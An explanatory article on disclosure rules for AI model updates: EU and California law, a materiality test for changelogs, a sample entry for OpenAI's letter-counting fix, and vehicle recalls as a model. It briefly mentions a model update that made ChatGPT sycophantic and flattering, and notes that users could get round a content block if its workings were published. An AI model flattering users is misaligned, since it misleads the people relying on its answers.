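The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as medical software. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), a change counts if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act and the provider didn't plan for it in the original safety assessment. Retraining that the provider described in advance doesn't count. These rules are very unlikely to cover a general chatbot that miscounts letters.

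Large general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Chan explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office their model spec, which describes how they intend the model to behave. They must also report on behaviours connected to systemic risks, including safety measures and serious incidents. If a change undermines their reasons for considering those risks acceptable, they must update their report. The reports go to the AI Office, so the public may never see the details.

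Chan thinks signatories probably have no such duty for behaviours unrelated to a systemic risk. On that reading, the duty doesn't cover letter counting or goblins. Sycophancy is less clear, because the code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, and a model that urges users to act on impulse could plausibly contribute to it.

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, has a similarly high threshold. Large developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The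 incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law doesn't cover an embarrassing wrong answer or a developer's claim to have corrected it.

Government purchasing rules come closer to covering everyday mistakes. A US executive order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts. Chan notes that agencies can ask vendors what they did that would affect the factual accuracy of a model's output, under the guidance accompanying the order. An agency could presumably use this to ask how a company had corrected a well-known error, but the answer would go to the agency rather than to the public.

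### Between disclosing everything and nothing

If the law doesn't settle what developers should publish about minor fixes, they need another rule. Ferrario and Hatherley develop one from a problem they call update opacity, which occurs when a system's answer to the same input changes and even an expert user can't tell why.

They argue that disclosing every change would fail because users would have to search through many trivial notices. Disclosing nothing would also fail, because people learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience out of date without their knowing. Stopping all updates would fail too, because a system that never changes gets worse as the world changes.

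Information can also fail to help if the developer didn't record it, if it's somewhere users can't find it in time, or if it's too technical for them to act on. A published changelog solves only some of these problems.

#### A test of materiality

Their answer is to disclose changes that are material, meaning large enough to affect how people should use or oversee the system. They propose that the developer choose a set of measurements before launch, such as accuracy and robustness, and repeat them after each update. Write m(t₀) for the results at launch and m(tᵢ) for the results after update i. The rule is:

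if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update

Δ measures how far apart the two sets of results are, and ε is the threshold. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose a developer measures accuracy on letter counting and arithmetic, and sets ε at 0.10. Each update raises accuracy on letter counting by 0.03 and lowers it on arithmetic by 0.01. Each version is only 0.04 away from the previous one, but after the third update the model is 0.12 away from the launch version, so the developer has to disclose the change. Comparing with the launch version catches large changes made in small steps. But if the developer never resets the baseline, almost every later update will also trigger a notice, which brings back the overload.

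The rule applies only to updates that leave the system meeting its required standard. If an update makes the system fall below that standard, the developer has to do more than publish a notice, and may need to withdraw the update or have the system reassessed.

#### The trouble with choosing the measurements

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with an imaginary system that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After hospitals update their scanners, the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who have used it for eight months have learned habits that don't suit the retrained model.

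They suggest a short notice on the doctor's screen saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, with a summary one click away and a full record for auditors. They also want the hospital to confirm that it received the notice. If a patient is later harmed because a doctor didn't know about the change, investigators can establish who was told what.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule. If the developer measured only overall accuracy, Δ would be tiny and nobody would be told about the elderly patients. OpenAI's launch tests had this problem in April 2025 because they didn't include sycophancy. Under a rule based on those tests, OpenAI might have announced that users liked the new version but given no warning about flattery.

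Materiality is easier to judge for a publicised fix, because the developer has told the public that they can now rely on the product for something it used to get wrong. The details of the fix are therefore material, even if the subject is trivial, such as how to spell the name of a fruit.

### An entry for the strawberry fix

OpenAI announced the strawberry fix without saying which model or layer had changed, what had caused the mistakes, or whether the company had tested any other word.

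The table shows what a proper entry might contain. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it did, so the table includes one version for a fix in training and another for an added instruction. All the test results and technical details are invented.

| | If OpenAI retrained the model | If OpenAI added an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Date and reach | 28 April 2026. ChatGPT on all plans by 30 April, and the API | 28 April 2026. ChatGPT on the web and phones, but not voice mode or the API |
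| Version | GPT-5.3 Instant, with the names of the snapshots before and after | GPT-5.3 Instant, same snapshot as before |
| Layer changed | Post-training | System prompt, with the new wording quoted |
| Cause | The model receives tokens instead of letters, and had too little practice at counting within them | As on the left. This change doesn't address it |
| Scope claimed | Any letter in a single English word | Direct questions about one English word |
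| Tests before and after | 500 words kept out of training, ten tries each: 61% right before, 93% after | The same words: 61% before, 84% after, and 61% with the instruction removed |
| Side effects | No change on 500 sums | No change on sums, but longer replies to spelling questions |
| Known remaining failures | Words with four or more of the same letter: 78% | Counts that form part of a longer task |
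| Next step | Repeat the test on every new model | Remove the instruction once a new model passes without it |

The second entry describes a surface patch, but it would still be far more useful than the words "at long last", because users would know not to trust the voice mode and programmers would know that the API still had the fault. OpenAI's explanation of the goblin habit had several of these elements, including the cause, the temporary instruction and a way to remove it.

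An entry like this also gives testers specific claims to check. If OpenAI wrote that it had changed only ChatGPT's system prompt, the same model snapshot should still make the old mistakes through the API. If it claimed that the fix worked for any single English word, a tester could disprove that in an evening by trying words from a dictionary.

The known failures would probably have been the most embarrassing part to write. If OpenAI had tested the names of even a few other fruits, it would probably have found the "cranberry" error. It could then have listed the error, narrowed its claim or delayed the post.

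A developer may not know what caused a failure, and the changelog entry should let the developer say so. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and a week later the company could offer only an "early assessment" of how they had interacted. Ferrario and Hatherley ask for a plain-language reason, such as a correction or a response to new data, and don't expect a full account of what happened inside the model.

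Chan proposes a similar report for serious departures from a model spec. It would describe the incident and its severity, the investigation, the steps taken to resolve it, and any changes meant to prevent a repeat. Developers would collect these reports in one place and could link each to the relevant part of the spec. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode covers most of that list but includes no measurement of the restored model. A report can therefore follow Chan's list without giving any evidence that the fix worked, so the entry above needs test results from before and after the fix.

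### Objections and possible replies

#### Developers could game the tests

A developer chooses its own test, so it can pick one that the new version passes. Any questions it publishes may also leak into the next model's training data.

An independent tester could deal with both problems by putting the same private questions to the old and new versions and publishing the scores. For letter counting this needn't take long, since with 200 new words a score of 93 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The tester would have to replace the questions after each test, because the developer could find them in its server logs.

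Replacing questions is easy for letter counting but takes more work for common-sense failures such as the car wash question, because people have to check each new scenario. The tester would also need access to the old version, which only the developer can provide once it has withdrawn the model.

If developers had to publish results, they might stop announcing fixes, or claim only that ChatGPT now answers the strawberry question correctly. The narrower claim would be an improvement because it would be true. Silence would be worse, though companies that want credit for a fix have to announce it somewhere. Chan raises a similar concern about model specs, which companies might make vaguer if they had to report how well their models followed them.

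#### Details could help attackers

If xAI explained exactly how Grok detects requests for sexualised images, some users would use the explanation to get round the block. Chan accepts that lists of monitoring measures could help attackers and that training methods can be trade secrets. Developers could therefore give a fuller changelog to auditors or large customers and remove some details from the public version.

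This doesn't justify withholding everything. xAI could publish which products its block covers and how often the block failed in testing without revealing how it works. Explaining how a chatbot counts letters poses no obvious security risk.

#### It would cost too much, and nobody would read it

The entry is meant only for faults that a developer has publicly claimed to fix, so developers wouldn't have to test every small update in this way, which would be a lot of work. Any developer that makes such a claim should already have tested it, so the main extra work is keeping the old version available and writing up the results.

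Overload is already a problem in existing release notes. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for 29 September 2026 have 16 entries, on subjects from subscription prices to meeting notes, and only one introduces a new model. A correction to letter counting would be easy to miss there. A separate, searchable list of known faults would work better, especially if the developer linked to the relevant entry when it announced a fix. Most people would never open the list, but journalists and customers with a particular problem could.

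#### The entry could be wrong

A changelog entry can be wrong by mistake or misleading on purpose. For fixes in the system prompt, Chan mentions a technical check called hardware-signed attestation. The processor running the model would produce a cryptographic signature, which outsiders could use to confirm that the prompt in use matches the published one. This might slow the service down, and Chan presents it as something developers could commit to in future. It would confirm only that the instruction was in the prompt, so someone would still have to test whether it worked.

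### How vehicle recalls compare

US vehicle recalls are an example of a stronger system. When a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA publishes the report, which describes the defect, the vehicles affected, how the manufacturer found out and what it will do. NHTSA doesn't normally test each remedy before drivers get it, but it can investigate if complaints continue and require further action if the remedy is inadequate.

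These rules apply to software too. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after an update that was supposed to deal with the problem. The district had cameras on its buses, so it could check Waymo's claim without access to the software.

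A chatbot's wrong answers rarely justify a formal recall. Recalls cover safety defects, and the car industry has a regulator with legal powers and decades of experience. But the format of a recall report would also suit minor faults, because it links a public description of the defect to a specific remedy and set of products. If developers used it, chatbot users could report cases where the announced remedy had failed, as the Austin school district did.
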